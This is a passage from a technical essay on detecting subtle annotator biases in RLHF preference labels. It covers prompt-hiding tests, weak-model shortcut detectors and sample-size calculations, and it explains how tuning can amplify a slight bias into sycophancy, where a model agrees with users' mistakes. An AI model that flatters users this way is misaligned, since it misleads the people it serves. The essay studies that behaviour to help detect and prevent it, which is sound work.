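The reasoning behind the SNLI test does not hold for preference data. The natural equivalent is to hide the prompt and show a model only the two responses, but some aspects of quality are visible without the prompt. For example, a response that contradicts itself is usually worse whatever the question was. Movva and colleagues could predict labels almost as well without the prompt as with it. By the logic of the SNLI test, nearly everything predictable about those labels would be an artefact, which is implausible.

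Like WIMHF's autoencoder, a model that can't see the prompt is also poorly suited to finding sycophancy.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that also depends on the prompt. In the paper's simple examples, a large difference between two responses in the prompt-free part reflects a bias in the data. The method is meant to make reward models work better on new prompts, not to identify biased labels.

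*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested reward models on solutions to reasoning problems. Cutting the question short barely changed the models' scores or rankings, but changing the numbers in the question did affect them. The scores seem to depend on whether the solution is consistent with the question, not on whether the question is complete. It is therefore risky to conclude that annotators ignored the prompt just because it has little effect on a model's scores.

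A stricter version of the test would hide both responses. If their order is random, a model that sees only the prompt should do no better than chance at predicting whether the left or right response wins. Accuracy clearly above 50% would mean that the order was not random or that annotators favoured a position. The test is sound, but it can't detect bias about the responses' content.

### Training a weak model to find shortcuts

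The second approach relies on the order in which models learn. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, expected a model to learn simple shortcuts before the real task. To check, they added a number to 30% of the examples in MNLI. The number matched the correct label in 60 to 90% of those examples, depending on the experiment. Early in training, BERT followed the number and ignored the text, so it was right on nearly all test examples where the number matched the label and wrong on nearly all where it didn't.

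To build a detector, the researchers trained a weak model on only 2,000 MNLI examples for three epochs. They then ran it on the remaining examples and treated those it got right with high confidence as potentially biased. They gave these examples less weight when training the main model.

The researchers tested the main model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer. Its accuracy rose from 61.5% to 68.6%. A version designed to correct for shared words reached 69.2%, only 0.6 percentage points higher than the model trained without naming the bias. Weak models trained from ten random starting points found similar shortcuts, although the researchers also saw one run fail and guess at random.

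The method depends on the bias being easier to learn than the task, but with preference labels the bias can be harder to learn. A weak model can quickly learn that people correctly reject gibberish, while recognising sycophancy requires comparing the response with the user's beliefs.

Even when the bias is simple, a weak model's confident predictions don't show which labels the bias changed. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs of equally good responses, length accounted for about 300 of the 800 labels that favoured the longer response. A weak model that had learned to favour length would flag all 800. This is better than using the reward gap, but only 37.5% of the flags would be right, compared with 30% for flagging labels at random.

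Slight biases are harder still to detect, because 2,000 examples contain little evidence of them. If a feature differs in 5% of pairs and wins in 52% of those, the sample has about 100 relevant pairs, with 52 wins and 48 losses. The planted number was much easier to learn. Even in the weakest version, about 600 of 2,000 examples would contain a number, and the number would match the label in 360 of them, compared with 200 by chance.

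As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this detector on human preference labels. Related work on reward models has focused more on removing biases than on finding them. For example, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) aims to correct biases more complex than a linear correlation between one feature and the reward.

### How many pairs a slight bias requires

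Suppose that a feature has no connection with quality, but annotators choose the response that has it 52% of the time. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no bias. The number of pairs required is approximately:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power, and the 0.02 is the difference between 52% and 50%. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

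Only pairs that differ in the feature count towards the 4,900. If 5% of pairs do, the dataset needs about 98,000 in total.

Testing more features requires more data. If a developer tests 32 independent features and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81% when there is no real bias. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of features. This raises the critical z-value from 1.96 to 3.16 and the number of relevant pairs needed to about 10,000. Getting that many would take about 200,000 pairs in total, more than the 160,800 in HH-RLHF's training set.

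| True win rate | Total pairs for one feature | Total pairs for 32 features |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3,900 | 8,000 |
| 55% | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| 52% | 98,000 | 200,000 |
| 51% | 390,000 | 800,000 |

A test of 32 features on HH-RLHF would still have about a 66% chance of detecting the 52% bias. The shortage of data is more serious for smaller datasets, rarer features and weaker biases.

The number of pairs needed depends much more on how rare a feature is than on how many features are tested. Testing 400 features, the number of principles that Findeis and colleagues generated, would require about 270,000 pairs, only around a third more than testing 32. Testing one feature would take 98,000 ordinary pairs, but 4,900 are enough if a developer creates counterfactual pairs that all differ in that feature.

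These calculations assume that labels are independent, which is optimistic when each annotator labels many pairs. If 49 people label 100 relevant pairs each and the correlation between one person's choices is just 0.01, the developer needs about twice as many pairs as they would with independent labels.

Trusted sets can also be too small to reveal a subtle bias. Influence functions found a planted length bias using 50 trusted pairs, but a win rate measured on 50 pairs has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. A set that size could not show whether the experts themselves have a bias that produces a 52% win rate.

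### How tuning can amplify a slight bias

A bias too slight to matter in any one comparison can still have a large effect on a tuned model. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of tuning that makes high-reward responses more likely but limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(t × reward)

Suppose that 52% of the time, annotators choose a response that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it. The reward model then scores agreement 0.08 higher. If reward does not vary within either kind of response, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.08 × t), where t measures how strongly tuning favours reward.

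| Tuning strength (t) | Agreement, if 30% before tuning | Agreement, if 1% before tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 49% | 2.2% |
| 30 | 83% | 10% |

The effect depends heavily on the original model. If that model rarely agrees with mistakes, tuning has little to amplify at first. Real responses also differ in many other ways that affect reward, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how a particular model will behave.

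Reward model training also has no threshold for statistical significance. Suppose 5% of HH-RLHF's pairs differed in some feature, and the response with the feature won 52% of the time. A reward model that fitted those labels exactly would probably score responses with the feature between 0.04 and 0.12 higher. It would almost certainly favour the feature, even though the test of 32 features would miss the bias about a third of the time.

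A win rate can also indicate bias in the wrong direction. In the analysis, the effect of weak tuning depends on the average log-odds across pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response. Suppose annotators choose agreement 60% of the time in nine such pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They choose agreement about 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction on average. With stronger tuning, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can reverse this.

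The link from labels to reward is exact only if the reward model can represent annotators' preferences perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that an imperfect reward model still favours agreement if the bias is large enough compared with the model's error. When win rates lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is one percentage point, the proof requires a bias above 0.11 in log-odds. The 52% bias is only 0.08, so the proof does not cover it, although the reward may still favour agreement.

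For each prompt containing a user's mistake, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and used reward models to compare their average rewards. They then had a different model generate several responses and selected the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and reduced it on the others. This supports the claim that tuning amplifies the reward model's bias, but the experiments didn't trace that bias to human labels.

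Shapira and colleagues suggest one way that a bias toward agreement could enter the labels. People who write a prompt and then judge the responses may believe the mistake in their own question, so they would favour responses that agree with it without meaning to reward flattery. The researchers conjecture that such labels produce more sycophantic reward models than labels from independent annotators, but they haven't tested this. A developer could test it by having both the prompt writers and other people label the same preference pairs. If 52% of one group's labels and 50% of the other's favoured agreement, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 9,800 labels from each group.
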